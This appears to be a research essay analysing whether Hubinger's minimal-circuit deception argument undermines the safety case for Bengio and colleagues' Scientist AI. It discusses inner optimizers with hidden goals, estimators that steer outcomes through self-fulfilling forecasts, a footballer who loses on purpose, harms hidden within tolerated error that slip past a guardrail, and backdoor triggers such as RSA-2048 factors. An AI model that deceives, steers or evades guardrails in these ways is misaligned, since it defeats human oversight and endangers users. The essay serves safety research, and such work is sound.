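But computing posterior probabilities doesn't always take a search. Suppose the context includes the results of 10 coin tosses, 7 of them heads, and the prior treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, the posterior probability of heads on the next toss is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.67. A circuit that counts, adds and divides can compute this exact average over infinitely many hypotheses without trying any of them. The procedure is general, since it handles any sequence of tosses, but it contains no inner search that could go wrong.

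So the case needs families of queries that have no such formula. Queries with many unstated causes, like why the grass is wet, are good candidates, because an estimator that uses little computation has to consider some explanations and ignore others.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and co-authors reach a similar conclusion from what competent prediction requires, without mentioning circuit size. To predict what will appear tomorrow on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a predictor can't model the whole world, so it has to choose which parts to model. They think any practical, competent predictor will need some internal planning or optimization to do this. It could manage its internal resources by searching over programs, and the search might find and run a misaligned one, even if the model otherwise predicts in exactly the right way. They add that an aligned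 agent would avoid this because it would care about the result, whereas a predictor has no such motive. Even so, they consider predictive models the easiest case for inner alignment among the approaches they know of that might be both safe and competitive.

The Scientist AI's design is some indirect evidence that good answers require search. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a network with finite resources can't compute the most accurate answer to every query, and compared its immediate answers to human intuition. They propose searching for short explanations at run time. If this search improves the answers, a network that has to answer in a single pass would presumably benefit from an internal version of it that takes little compute.

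They also allow that a theory could, as a last resort, specify the parameters of a specialised machine learning model, although the prior would disfavour such a long theory. An estimator asked for predictions under that theory would have to approximate the model's outputs.

The visible search could also reduce the pressure for a hidden one. Hubinger and co-authors suggest having models do more of their work in explicit reasoning steps, so that a model can carry out powerful tasks without being able to run a whole search over algorithms in one pass. This works only if the combined steps can oversee such a search before a single pass can run one.

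### Where a harmful answer can sit

Only the posterior has zero loss, so an estimator that reaches zero loss gives the posterior's answers even if it contains an inner search, and it cannot give a deceptive answer of its own.

A harmful answer must therefore equal the posterior, differ from it on a query that training doesn't cover, or differ from it on a covered query with extra loss that fits within the tolerated error $\varepsilon$. These cases correspond to the three ways a harmful circuit could pass in Hubinger's setting.

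### Harm in the posterior

A true answer can be dangerous. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, describes someone who asks how to cure cancer and receives a sequence of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. The Scientist AI returns probabilities rather than plans, but a user could ask it to score many candidate plans. A comment under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes a similar problem. A model has to predict the actions of a character, Dr Nefarious, who wants to influence others through their predictions of him. A correct prediction gives him that influence, so the model can withhold it only by predicting incorrectly.

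None of this depends on the circuit's size, since a huge estimator that matched the posterior perfectly would give the same answers. The commenter makes a similar distinction and thinks that the real inner alignment problem is the manipulation of an imperfect internal search, while the other apparent cases come from a badly chosen objective or from ordinary failures to generalise.

The posterior may also include theories that fit the data but contain a hidden goal. Hubinger and co-authors point out that a predictor that searches very generally over hypotheses will include the hypothesis that its data come from a simulation, whose operators could then influence its predictions. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues responded to the general worry about hidden goals by noting that ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would cut a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024.

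With that penalty, averaging protects well against a theory with a hidden goal. Suppose an honest theory puts the probability of some harm at 0.2, and a theory with a hidden goal fits the data equally well but puts it at 0. The average is 0.2 × 1,024/1,025, or about 0.1998. An estimator that searches for one theory and runs it doesn't have this protection. If it settles on the theory with the hidden goal, it answers 0, even though that theory has a negligible share of the posterior. This answer differs from the posterior average, so it counts as error on any query that training covers.

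The posterior that training aims at may also differ slightly from the ideal one. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 that the system may have to use the inference network itself to estimate how well each theory fits the data. The network will tend to underestimate the fit of theories that take a lot of computation to use, so those theories will get too little weight. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a further obstacle to hidden agendas, since planning a takeover takes computation. But the same error would equally affect a true theory whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out, such as one on which harm builds up through a long chain of events. If training then treats the resulting weights as correct, the loss won't reflect the mistake.

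### Queries that training does not cover

Some queries have no correct answer to train towards. A conditional probability is a ratio, and both parts are zero if the context is impossible, such as one stating that a coin landed heads on its only toss and that nobody ever tossed it. Any answer is then compatible with the training objective. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a hidden agentic process could exploit this freedom to influence the world, for example through self-fulfilling prophecies, and proposed rejecting inconsistent queries.

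Most queries that have a correct answer never come up in training. The valve family has about 2.8 × 10^19 queries, counting the eight possible unsolved cases for each set of examples. A training run that drew a trillion of them would reach fewer than one in ten million. The average loss $J(Q)$ includes all of them in principle, but developers can measure the loss only on the queries they draw. So for nearly every query in this family, the estimator relies on a procedure that training has checked only on other queries.

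### Harm inside the tolerated error

Suppose a query asks how likely it is that releasing some answer will lead to serious harm. The posterior probability is 0.2 and the estimator says 0.001. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of loss open as long as the posterior is its only minimiser, so we can use the logarithmic loss, a standard choice, which charges a forecaster minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. For a posterior probability $p$ and an answer $q$, the expected extra loss from not reporting $p$ is

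$$d(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.001$, this is 0.2 × 5.30 − 0.8 × 0.22, or about 0.88 nats (the unit for losses in natural logarithms). That's a large penalty on a single query, since the honest answer has an expected loss of only 0.50 nats.

But if such queries carry one millionth of the training weight, they raise the average loss by only about 0.0000009 nats. That is the same increase as from being off by less than a tenth of a percentage point on every question whose true probability is one half. With squared error, the increase would be even smaller, about 0.00000004.

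More generally, an estimator can give such answers on a set of queries with total weight $w$ whenever $w \times d$ fits into the part of $\varepsilon$ that its other errors leave unused. The smallest circuit uses this slack where it saves the most gates. Suppose that leaving out one 39-gate check causes the error above. If the check matters on a tenth of the training weight, dropping it adds 0.088 nats to the weighted error. If it matters on a millionth, dropping it saves the same 39 gates and adds almost no error. A minimal circuit therefore tends to lose accuracy on rare queries first. Queries about unprecedented dangers are likely to be rare unless the designers give them more weight, as Bengio and colleagues require.

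Bengio and colleagues accept that errors of this kind will occur. In the 2026 paper, they note that any estimator with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries, much as an established scientific theory can fail when experiments reach a new regime. They expect such queries to become rarer as training continues. In the 2025 paper, they describe one way the errors could arise. They compare training the part of the system that proposes theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where nothing short of visiting every spot guarantees finding them all. They suggest supplying every theory that human scientists have already proposed, but the system could still miss unknown theories. If it misses the only theory that predicts a harm, it will confidently underestimate the probability of that harm.

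The guardrail depends on these same estimates. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability of harm p, by at least a set amount. If the posterior probability of harm is 0.001 when the system withholds the answer and 0.2 when it releases it, the log-odds rise by about 5.5. If the estimator gives 0.001 in both cases, the calculated rise is zero and the guardrail lets the answer through.

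An estimator that drops rare checks to save gates isn't pursuing a goal, and its errors needn't favour any particular outcome. But if it leaves out unusual ways for things to go wrong, it will underestimate harm more often than it overestimates it. That would be enough for harmful behaviour in Hubinger's 2019 sense, which doesn't require a hidden goal, but not for a harm that needs many errors across many queries to serve the same end.

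## The case that training towards the posterior escapes the argument

Bengio and colleagues are mainly worried about harms that require many errors serving the same end, such as an AI system slowly freeing itself from human oversight. They argue that training towards the posterior does not push errors towards a common end, and that errors very rarely combine this way by chance. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the underlying idea as a reduction, in which safety follows if developers can train a system to be honest.

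Bengio and colleagues call an estimator honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model it is, and not on any preference about what those answers will cause. An honest estimator can still be wrong if its data are misleading or it runs out of compute.

### One correct answer per query

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues relied heavily on the posterior having a single value for every query with a possible context. A hidden agent inside the network therefore cannot choose among equally accurate answers.

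Forecasts that make themselves true seem to bring back the network's freedom to choose between accurate answers. If the system announces a 90% chance of a run on a bank, worried depositors may withdraw their money and cause one, while an announcement of 10% may reassure them and prevent it, so either forecast could prove accurate. The 2025 answer was to ask for the probability in an imagined world where the forecast has no influence. The 2026 design treats releasing a forecast as an event with consequences. "How likely is a run if the system releases 90%?" has one correct answer, and so does the same question about 10%. The network answers both. Ordinary code outside the network then chooses which forecast to release, using written criteria that people can audit, such as a preference for the forecast with less risk of harm.

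This settles what a perfect estimator does, but a vast number of estimators differ slightly from the posterior. The dispute with Hubinger is about which of these is likely to result from training.

### What scheming costs

According to the 2025 paper, a theory with a hidden agenda has a lower prior probability because it takes more bits to describe, and it also needs more computation. The network that estimates probabilities never has enough computation, so any it uses to plan a takeover makes its predictions less precise somewhere else.

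This is the same idea as Christiano's, that a minimal circuit has no gates to spare for scheming. Bengio and colleagues consider a trained network, so the extra computation lowers accuracy instead of adding gates.

Hubinger's reply to Christiano therefore also carries over. If the estimator finds its rules by inner search, the computation that the winning rule uses hardly affects the total. In the earlier example, a winner that took four times as many steps as its rivals added less than half a per cent to the total. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how fast error falls as computation grows. If doubling the computation cut the error by 7%, losing half a per cent of the computation would raise the error by about 0.05%, which random variation between training runs could easily hide.

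Elaborate plans would require far more than half a per cent, so the budget argument may well hold for them. It gives much less protection against a simple rule that does harm without planning. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that the threat of hidden agendas needs more research.

### Training that ignores consequences

The argument in the 2026 paper depends mainly on the training signal instead of the computing budget. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants to forecast the result correctly. The player can forecast defeat and then lose on purpose. A network could learn to do the same if training rewarded it for forecasts that came true after their release.

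Consequence-invariant training forbids rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting an estimator for what happens when its answers go out. This also rules out less obvious cases, such as saving several versions of the network during training and keeping the one whose released forecasts turned out best. Developers may record what happened after a release, but only as ordinary data for a later training run. The network still learns to predict the effects of its own answers, because the guardrail needs those predictions.

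Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, based on shuffling the future. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published probability of "up" becomes the actual probability if it lies between a quarter and three quarters, so any forecast in that range is correct. An estimator could therefore steer the number towards 10 without making an inaccurate forecast, by publishing 0.75 whenever the number was below 10 and 0.25 whenever it was above.

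Suppose we swap "up" and "down" throughout the future. The prior gives the swapped future the same probability as the original, so a consequence-invariant estimator has to treat the two alike. If it pushes the number up at −5, it must push it down just as strongly at 5. The steering estimator pushes up at both, so it isn't consequence-invariant. The exact posterior is always consequence-invariant, because the shuffles change neither the prior nor the past, which contains all the training data.

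Bengio and colleagues point out gaps in this protection. An estimator that steers the number to 0 satisfies the condition, because pushing up from below zero and down from above is already symmetrical. The strength of the protection also depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether queries can express them, neither of which they analyse. They also impose the condition on the training process, not on every network it produces along the way, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors.

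A search for the smallest circuit obeys the ban on rewarding consequences because it compares losses and gate counts, not what happens after an answer is given. In Hubinger's argument, the harm comes from the rule that an inner search happens to find, and nothing has to reward the harm. So the ban rules out the footballer's route to harm but not the one Hubinger describes.

The formal version is stricter. It requires training to treat an estimator and its shuffled counterpart alike. The two may need different numbers of gates, so a preference for small circuits would generally violate this requirement, as would any tendency of neural networks to learn some functions more easily than their shuffled counterparts. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and hard to certify from a system's behaviour. They may want to relax it, and they leave its exact relation to the informal ban for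 future work.

### The safety theorem

Even if training never rewards steering, it could produce a dangerous estimator by accident. The paper's central theorem bounds the probability of that.

The designers choose a harmful event, H, and a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$. An estimator counts as dangerous if answering queries behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering. Both probabilities of H come from the posterior. With a limit of 1, if H has probability 0.001 without answers and 0.002 with them, the log-odds rise by about 0.7 and the estimator is acceptable. If the answers raise the probability to 0.01, the log-odds rise by 2.3 and the estimator is dangerous.

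The next step is to sort estimators into loss bands, each containing estimators that are about equally far from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous estimators in any band before training, with each estimator weighted by its probability under random initialisation. Training then moves the network between bands, and may also favour some estimators over others within a band. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase a band's dangerous fraction.

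Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of dangerous estimators and $\nu_t$ for the probabilities of ending up with each estimator after $t$ steps of training. Then

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_B \nu_t(\mathcal{A} \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \;\le\; \sum_B C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}\,\nu_t(B) = C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The sum is over the bands $B$. The inequality holds because the dangerous fraction of each band starts at $R_{\text{shell}}$ at most and grows by at most a factor of $C_{\text{bad}}$. The band probabilities sum to one, which gives the final product. For example, if at most 3 in a million estimators in each band are dangerous at the start, and training multiplies that fraction by at most ten, the chance of a dangerous result is at most 30 in a million, whichever bands the training run passes through.

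Like the merging step in Hubinger's proof, this is a few lines of algebra, and all the dispute is over the premises. Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality and argue informally that both numbers are small. They say in their conclusion that the case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ "has not yet been formally established for specific scenarios". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, likewise says that the result rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

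The safety case also requires the posterior to be safe behind the guardrail. Checking answers one at a time doesn't establish this, because small effects could accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the effects added up, the total rise would be 10. The case also requires that nobody has engineered the prior or the dataset so that honest answers lead to harm.

Even if the bound on $C_{\text{bad}}$ is wrong, the estimator approaches the posterior as its computation grows, and in the limit it is as safe as the posterior. But the minimal-circuit argument is about estimators with a limited budget, which never reach that limit, so the answer to it depends on the theorem's two numbers.

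### Why dangerous estimators should be rare

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. The chatbot would have to wear each user down gradually, and the guardrail would have to approve the damaging replies. With 100 users and 100 critical replies to each, that requires 10,000 wrong approvals. If one estimator in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

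Bengio (2025) made an earlier version of the argument using the board game Go, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He assumed that about one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent and that a game takes about 100 moves, so random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$. He used such figures to measure how agentic a system is, and concluded that predictors able to achieve difficult goals fill an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors.

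Go also shows why the argument needs consequence-invariant training. Go programs win because their designers reward them for winning, and that reward guides training to strategies that random play would never find. Bengio and colleagues compare a difficult harm to a needle in a haystack, which nobody finds reliably without some signal that they are getting closer, and their training method provides no such signal.

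An appendix to the 2026 paper refines the estimate for each loss band:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A} \mid B) \le \exp\big[K_B(t) + K_B^{\mu} + \log N_H(B) - d_B\Psi_B\big].$$

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $d_B\Psi_B$ | How rare dangerous estimators would be if the band were spread evenly over all the ways of missing the posterior |
| $\log N_H(B)$ | How many different patterns of error would lead to H |
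| $K_B^{\mu}$, initialization distortion | How much more often a randomly initialised network is dangerous than the even spread would suggest |
| $K_B(t)$, feature localization | How well the features that training responds to, such as gradients, happen to single out dangerous estimators |

The rarity term can be very large. Suppose an estimator's errors form a vector with one coordinate for each query, and vectors in a band are equally likely to point in any direction. With a million queries, of which 100 matter for H, the coordinates that matter contain on average one ten-thousandth of a vector's squared length. If an estimator is dangerous only when they contain at least one hundredth, the appendix's formula gives a rarity term of about 18,100, so fewer than one vector in $10^{7800}$ is dangerous. Even if the other three terms added up to thousands, the bound would still be tiny.

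### One fault, many errors

The figure of $10^{-20{,}000}$ depends on treating the 10,000 approvals as separate chances to go wrong, and an economical estimator is unlikely to work like that. LawZero argues that efficient prediction has to draw on general structure and can't consist of memorised facts. The 2026 design even requires every prediction about the future to reuse a causal mechanism that also operated in the past, much as one law of gravity covers yesterday's tides and tomorrow's.

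Suppose the estimator behind the chatbot's guardrail judges each reply only by its wording and ignores the slow effect of months of conversation. Each reply looks kind, so the guardrail approves all 10,000. The estimator doesn't aim to harm anyone. The push toward harm comes from the chatbot, for example because its developers rewarded it for keeping users talking, and the guardrail fails to stop it each time because the estimator ignores the same effect.

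If one estimator in 100 has this fault and the other 99 judge every reply correctly, any given approval is wrong in 1% of estimators, as in the original example, but all 10,000 approvals are also wrong together in 1% of estimators. A 1% error rate on single approvals is compatible with any rate of joint failure from zero to 1%, so it can't establish that dangerous estimators are rare.

The figure for Go has the same weakness. Random play would win 1,000 games in a row with probability $10^{-200{,}000}$, whereas a program that plays well uses the same code in every game. Winning play is much easier to find among short programs than among random sequences of moves.

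Bengio and colleagues allow for this. They call the one-in-100 figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual fraction of dangerous estimators, whatever makes them dangerous. Their argument excludes uncoordinated honest mistakes. A shared fault is a coordinated honest mistake, so it meets the theorem's definition of danger if it raises the risk of H enough. But the reasoning that is supposed to make such estimators rare doesn't cover shared faults.

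In the refined bound, a shared fault can show up as initialization distortion. The even spread treats an estimator's errors on a million queries as a million separate quantities, but a real network uses the same weights for all its answers, so its errors on similar queries tend to be correlated even before training. If one in a million randomly initialized networks in the band had the chatbot fault, and only one pattern of error led to H, the distortion term in the numerical example would have to be at least 18,086, which would cancel nearly all of the 18,100.

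The paper suggests that choosing the starting point carefully could make the distortion favourable. A network whose first answers are all near 50% starts far from confidently dismissing a danger. This is less reassuring in the low-loss bands, because many queries have answers close to 0 or 1, and an estimator that does well on them can't answer near 50% every time.

Another problem, which Bengio and colleagues also name, is that loss bands can have flat directions, along which an estimator can change a great deal while its loss barely moves. If harmful errors lie along these directions, dangerous estimators may be common and the rarity term can collapse. Errors on queries with little training weight lie along flat directions, and they are also the first errors a minimal circuit makes.

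### Where the smallest circuit fits in

The theorem is about the typical members of a loss band, whereas Hubinger's argument is about the smallest one. Only one estimator in a billion in a band could be dangerous, and it could be the smallest. If training always ended with the smallest estimator in its band, it would raise the dangerous fraction from one in a billion to 1. $C_{\text{bad}}$ would then have to be at least a billion and the product $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$ at least 1, so the theorem would still be true but would no longer rule anything out.

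Real training doesn't pick the smallest estimator, so whether the argument applies depends on how strongly training is biased towards small estimators and whether that bias favours dangerous ones. The refined bound covers this in its feature localization term. Bengio and colleagues expect that term to grow with the number of coordinated errors a harm requires, not with the astronomically larger number of queries. They reason that training has no direct information about which estimators are dangerous, so any correlation between its bias and danger would be accidental.

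Hubinger's argument gives one reason the correlation might not be accidental. If training favours estimators that use little computation, and those estimators tend to leave out checks for slow or unusual harms, then low computation would be correlated with danger. This would not break the ban on rewarding consequences, because no one would be rewarding the estimator for doing harm. The size of the effect is unknown. A modest preference for less computation could multiply the dangerous fraction by ten, which would hardly matter if the fraction started at $10^{-7800}$ but would matter a lot if a shared fault had already raised it to one in 100.

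### Training weight on questions about harm

Shared procedures also make faults easier to correct. If 10,000 errors all come from one faulty procedure, every query that uses it produces a correction, and fixing it once removes them all, whereas training has to fix unrelated errors one by one. Requiring future predictions to reuse past mechanisms also helps, because an estimator that underrates gradual manipulation will have trouble explaining past cases of it, and those cases can be in the training data.

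Bengio and colleagues also require that questions about harm, in the form the guardrail uses, receive at least a minimum share of the training weight. Suppose that share is 5%, and a fault makes the estimator give 0.001 where the posterior is 0.2 on one harm query in ten. Each such error adds 0.88 nats, as calculated earlier, so the fault adds 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.88, or 0.0044 nats, to the average loss. An estimator whose total loss was below 0.0044 couldn't have the fault.

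But the minimum applies to all the queries about H combined. If long conversations that slowly wear a user down make up only one in 10,000 harm queries, the same fault adds 0.0000044 nats and can survive until the loss is a thousand times lower. Setting a separate minimum for each kind of route to H would give much better protection, but designers can do that only for the routes they have thought of, and a fault is most likely to last on the routes they missed.

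### The replies on inner optimizers

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider the possibility that training produces an inner optimizer that generalises towards goals nobody rewarded. They argue that bringing about H takes a structured pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare at every level of loss. They apply this argument whether the errors come from an inner optimizer, from ordinary approximation, or from a posterior that explains the data by a hidden strategic actor.

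But an inner search that handles many queries is itself a shared procedure. If it is biased towards some end, it can bias the answers to every query in the same direction without any further coincidence. The chance of this depends on how many estimators in a band contain such a search, and multiplying the probabilities of separate errors doesn't measure that. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a forum post, takes the opposite view from Bengio and colleagues. It argues that the model that best predicts past data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of heuristics. Counting the estimators within a low-loss band could decide between the two views, but Bengio and colleagues haven't yet done this for any particular harm.

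The Explainer provides a further defence. An inner optimizer would have to either reveal its purposes in the Explainer's statements or keep its false probabilities consistent across the whole chain of reasoning. The training loss penalises inconsistency, so a deceptive chain would be at some disadvantage.

This defence works less well against a fault that affects many answers, because the same network assesses every statement. A network that underestimates slow manipulation would give low probabilities both to "this user is becoming dependent on the chatbot" and to serious harm. These answers are consistent with each other, so only evidence about what happens to users would expose the error.

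The Explainer also can't express anything the network represents in a form that words don't capture, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Asked after the 2025 talk which part of the programme might prove hard, Bengio named the risk that statements about unobserved facts drift from their ordinary meanings. He said there were arguments against this but it couldn't be ruled out completely, and suggested checking the estimator's understanding of such statements against that of a normal language model.

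### How researchers could test the premises

The paper proposes a way to refute its claim about rarity. Researchers would randomly initialise many networks independently, train them, and record which loss bands they pass through. They would then look for dangerous estimators in narrow bands by red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour). If they found many dangerous estimators in one band, $R_{\text{shell}}$ could not be small. To look for feature localization, they would compare estimators with the same loss and check whether gradients, curvature or the state of the optimiser predicted which ones were dangerous.

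Finding no dangerous estimators in a test would be weak evidence that they are rare. If 1,000 independently trained estimators all proved safe, the true fraction of dangerous ones could still be about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Measuring the fraction before training is even harder, because a randomly initialised network almost never has a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics that can reach rare states. They accept that tests alone can't certify that the fraction is small.

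The shared-fault objection may be easier to test, because it predicts that an estimator that makes one error will tend to make others. Researchers could check how many of the trained estimators that wrongly approve one damaging reply also approve a second, in a different conversation with a different user. In the chatbot example, about one in 100 would do so if the errors were independent, and nearly all would if they came from a shared fault.

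## Narrowing the query distribution or fixing the query set

Hubinger's argument applies only when there are so many tasks that a circuit that learns the answers needs fewer gates than one that stores them. Designers choose which queries an estimator has to answer, so they could try to keep the number of queries too small for this to hold. One option is to write a finite list of complete queries before training and have ordinary code refuse everything else. A looser option is to restrict only the subject, for example to drug interactions, and let users ask anything about it.

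### Storing answers against computing them

A circuit that stores an answer needs gates to recognise the query and a few more to output the answer. Recognising a 1,000-bit query (about 125 characters of text) takes 999 gates, because each gate merges two signals into one and a single signal has to remain at the end. Each stored answer therefore takes roughly 1,000 gates.

Nobody knows the size of the smallest general procedure that answers queries well. If it had $10^{12}$ gates, and storing each query took $10^3$, storage would take fewer gates for any list shorter than $10^{12}/10^3 = 10^9$ queries. Ten thousand complete queries would take $10^7$ gates, a hundred-thousandth of the size of the general procedure. The smallest circuit for that list would be a lookup table, which has no inner search that could select a harmful rule.

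But if each of the 10,000 queries has a blank $b$-bit field where users enter new evidence, each one becomes $2^b$ complete queries.

| Bits in the blank field | Complete queries | Gates to store the answers | Compared with $10^{12}$ gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^4$ | $10^7$ | 100,000 times smaller |
| 10 | $1.0 \times 10^7$ | $1.0 \times 10^{10}$ | About 100 times smaller |
| 17 | $1.3 \times 10^9$ | $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ | Slightly larger |
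| 60 | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 12 trillion times larger |

Storing answers loses its advantage at 17 bits of evidence, about two characters of text. The valve queries carry 60 bits, and no physical circuit could store their answers.

These figures assume that every entry has its own gates, and a cleverer design could share gates between entries. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that sharing can save only a limited number of gates if the answers follow no pattern. He proved this by counting circuits. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits has 1,048,576 answers, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ such functions. Writing down a circuit of 30,000 gates takes 34 bits per gate: 4 for the type of gate and 15 for the source of each of its two inputs. The total is 1,020,000 bits, so circuits of this size can compute at most $2^{1{,}020{,}000}$ different functions, which is fewer than one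 in $2^{28{,}000}$ of them. Almost every function of 20 bits therefore needs more than 30,000 gates. Checking for an odd number of ones takes only 19 gates because its answers follow a pattern.

A patternless function of $n$ bits generally needs about $2^n/n$ gates. With a 60-bit field and yes-or-no answers, that is $1.9 \times 10^{16}$ gates for a single query on the list, still 19,000 times the size of the general procedure. For the whole list of 10,000 queries, using the smallest possible table would move the break-even point from 17 bits of evidence to about 32.

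### Shah's objection and Hubinger's reply

In the discussion under *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected an efficient program to contain the results of a search, not the search itself. He pointed out that a table of those results can be much smaller than the number of possible situations suggests. If a task involves no chance, the table needs only the moves that the best policy makes. A game of 100 moves against an opponent who always replies the same way takes 100 entries, however many positions the rules allow. If the game includes ten coin tosses, the table has to cover all 1,024 ways it can unfold.

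For an estimator, a list of complete queries is like the game without chance, because the designers know every input in advance. Evidence that users enter later is like the coin tosses.

Hubinger's counterexample of arbitrary convex functions relied on a set of tasks too large for any table, and Hubinger added that looking up an entry in a huge table also takes computation. Shah answered that real systems only ever face finitely many inputs. That is true, but a finite set can have $10^{22}$ members. Whether Shah's objection holds therefore depends on how much of each query is left unspecified until after training, and it does hold for a short list of complete queries.

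The two also disagreed about what "fastest" means. An ordinary computer can find one entry among a billion sorted ones in about 30 comparisons. A circuit has to process the whole table each time, because every gate runs on every input. Shah at first argued that selecting for speed and selecting for small circuits would have much the same effect, but later withdrew the claim. An ordinary neural network is closer to a circuit, because it uses nearly all its weights for every answer. But designers who settle on a fixed list of queries don't need an efficient network and could store the answers in a database.

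Shah's remaining objection is harder to dismiss. Shah thought people learn from examples when they don't understand a problem well enough to write down good heuristics. When inputs have a reasonable amount of structure, a search that ignores it wastes most of its computation. Laplace's formula for coin tosses, for example, needs neither a table nor a search. The break-even calculation can rule out storage, but it doesn't determine whether a search or heuristics would replace it.

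### Who computes the stored answers

The answers to a fixed list of queries would most likely come from a large general estimator, and Hubinger's argument applies to that estimator as much as before. Exact calculation is infeasible for realistic queries, and human experts would supply their opinions, not the posterior.

Using the general estimator only to build a fixed table of answers still has advantages. Reviewers could check every answer. At ten minutes each, 10,000 answers would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The finished table also can't react to anything that happens later. A hidden trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048 can't reach it, because the table accepts only queries written before training, and nobody can put the factors into those queries unless they already know them. If the general estimator would misbehave only in circumstances that arise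 after deployment, the table won't contain that misbehaviour.

Reviewers can't catch every error, and the answers on the list that matter most for safety may be the hardest for them to check. For example, if the posterior probability of some unprecedented harm is 0.2 and the general estimator gives 0.001, the reviewers may have no better estimate of their own to compare it with.

A complete query also can't include evidence that arrives after it is written. Suppose the list includes the probability of a run on a certain bank in June, given everything known in January. If the bank reports large losses in March, users can't enter the news, and the stored answer is out of date. Under the rules of Bengio and colleagues, developers could add the news to the dataset $D_n$ for a later training run, instead of putting it in the context $x$.

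The posterior is the same whether the evidence is in the context or in the dataset, but the estimator is not. Evidence in the context requires a circuit that can learn from it when the query arrives. If the evidence is in the dataset, that learning happens during training and the resulting table stays small. However, the estimator must then be retrained and reviewed again whenever the evidence changes, which is the repetition amortized inference was meant to avoid.

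### Questions that are not on the list

If designers cut the enormous family of queries in the 2026 design down to a short list, zero loss determines only the answers to queries on that list. Fixing the list therefore helps only if the system refuses all other queries.

In the earlier example of yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, if training covers 1,000 of the 1,048,576 inputs, then $2^{1{,}047{,}576}$ different functions give the right answers on all of the training inputs. The smallest circuit that computes one of them gives whatever answers on the other inputs keep it small. A circuit chosen only because it reproduces the temperature on each of the last ten days may store just those ten numbers, and its output for the eleventh day could be anything.

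The paper's accuracy claims depend on the same condition. Bengio and colleagues assume that the estimator approaches the posterior on the distribution of queries that users will ask after deployment, and they define their safeguard against overconfidence on that distribution too. Neither the accuracy claims nor the safeguard would apply to an estimator that developers trained on one narrow set of queries and then opened to the public.

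Ordinary code can enforce a fixed list of queries by comparing the user's text with the entries. Restricting queries to a subject is harder, because whatever judges whether a query belongs has to handle arbitrary text. For example, a question about which two medicines a doctor would fail to detect in a blood test is about medicines, but it's also about poisoning someone.

### What a short list costs the safety theorem

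Narrowing the queries can also weaken the protections that Bengio and colleagues rely on. Their argument that dangerous estimators are rare depends on having vastly more queries than the number of errors needed to cause a harm. In the earlier example, 100 queries out of a million mattered for the harm, and by the formula, fewer than one in $10^{7800}$ estimators were dangerous.

Suppose the designers keep the same 100 queries that matter but cut the total to 10,000. Those 100 now account for one hundredth of an estimator's squared error on average, which is exactly the level that counted as dangerous in the example, so the formula gives no bound. If only 10 of the 10,000 queries mattered, the bound would be about one in $10^{30}$, which is still tiny but leaves much less room for the distortions that the full bound has to allow for.

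The consequence invariance condition also rules out less. It compares each query with its mirror image in a shuffled future, so it applies only if the mirror image is also a permitted query. In the example of the number that goes up or down, the condition ruled out steering towards 10 by comparing positions above zero with positions below it. A list that covered only positions 1 to 20 would contain no such mirror images, so the condition would not rule out an estimator that steered the number to 10.

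None of this matters if people have checked every answer on the list, because they don't need a theorem about what training is likely to produce. It does matter if designers concentrate the queries on a hazardous subject, leave too many to check, and still rely on the theorem. A larger share of the queries then bears on the harm, which weakens the theorem's rarity argument.

### Narrow subjects that still call for learning

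A subject can be narrow and still contain an astronomical number of queries, as the valve family does with one valve and three features.

Christiano's example in *Open question* was a circuit that predicts the behaviour of one person. Restricting the circuit to one person simplifies its task less than it seems to. Given the rules of an unfamiliar card game, this person can read them, form a plan and play. To predict their moves from the same rules, the circuit has to work out what the rules allow and what a player with this person's habits would try to do. Predicting one adult who can learn new games therefore involves most of what predicting any adult involves, and the individual's habits add comparatively little.

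For other subjects, a much simpler circuit may be enough. One that uses a patient's age, weight and kidney function to predict how quickly the body clears a drug may need only a formula with a few constants. But if the context can also include the patient's own account of what they have taken, a good estimate has to allow for the patient being mistaken or lying, so the circuit again has to account for human behaviour.

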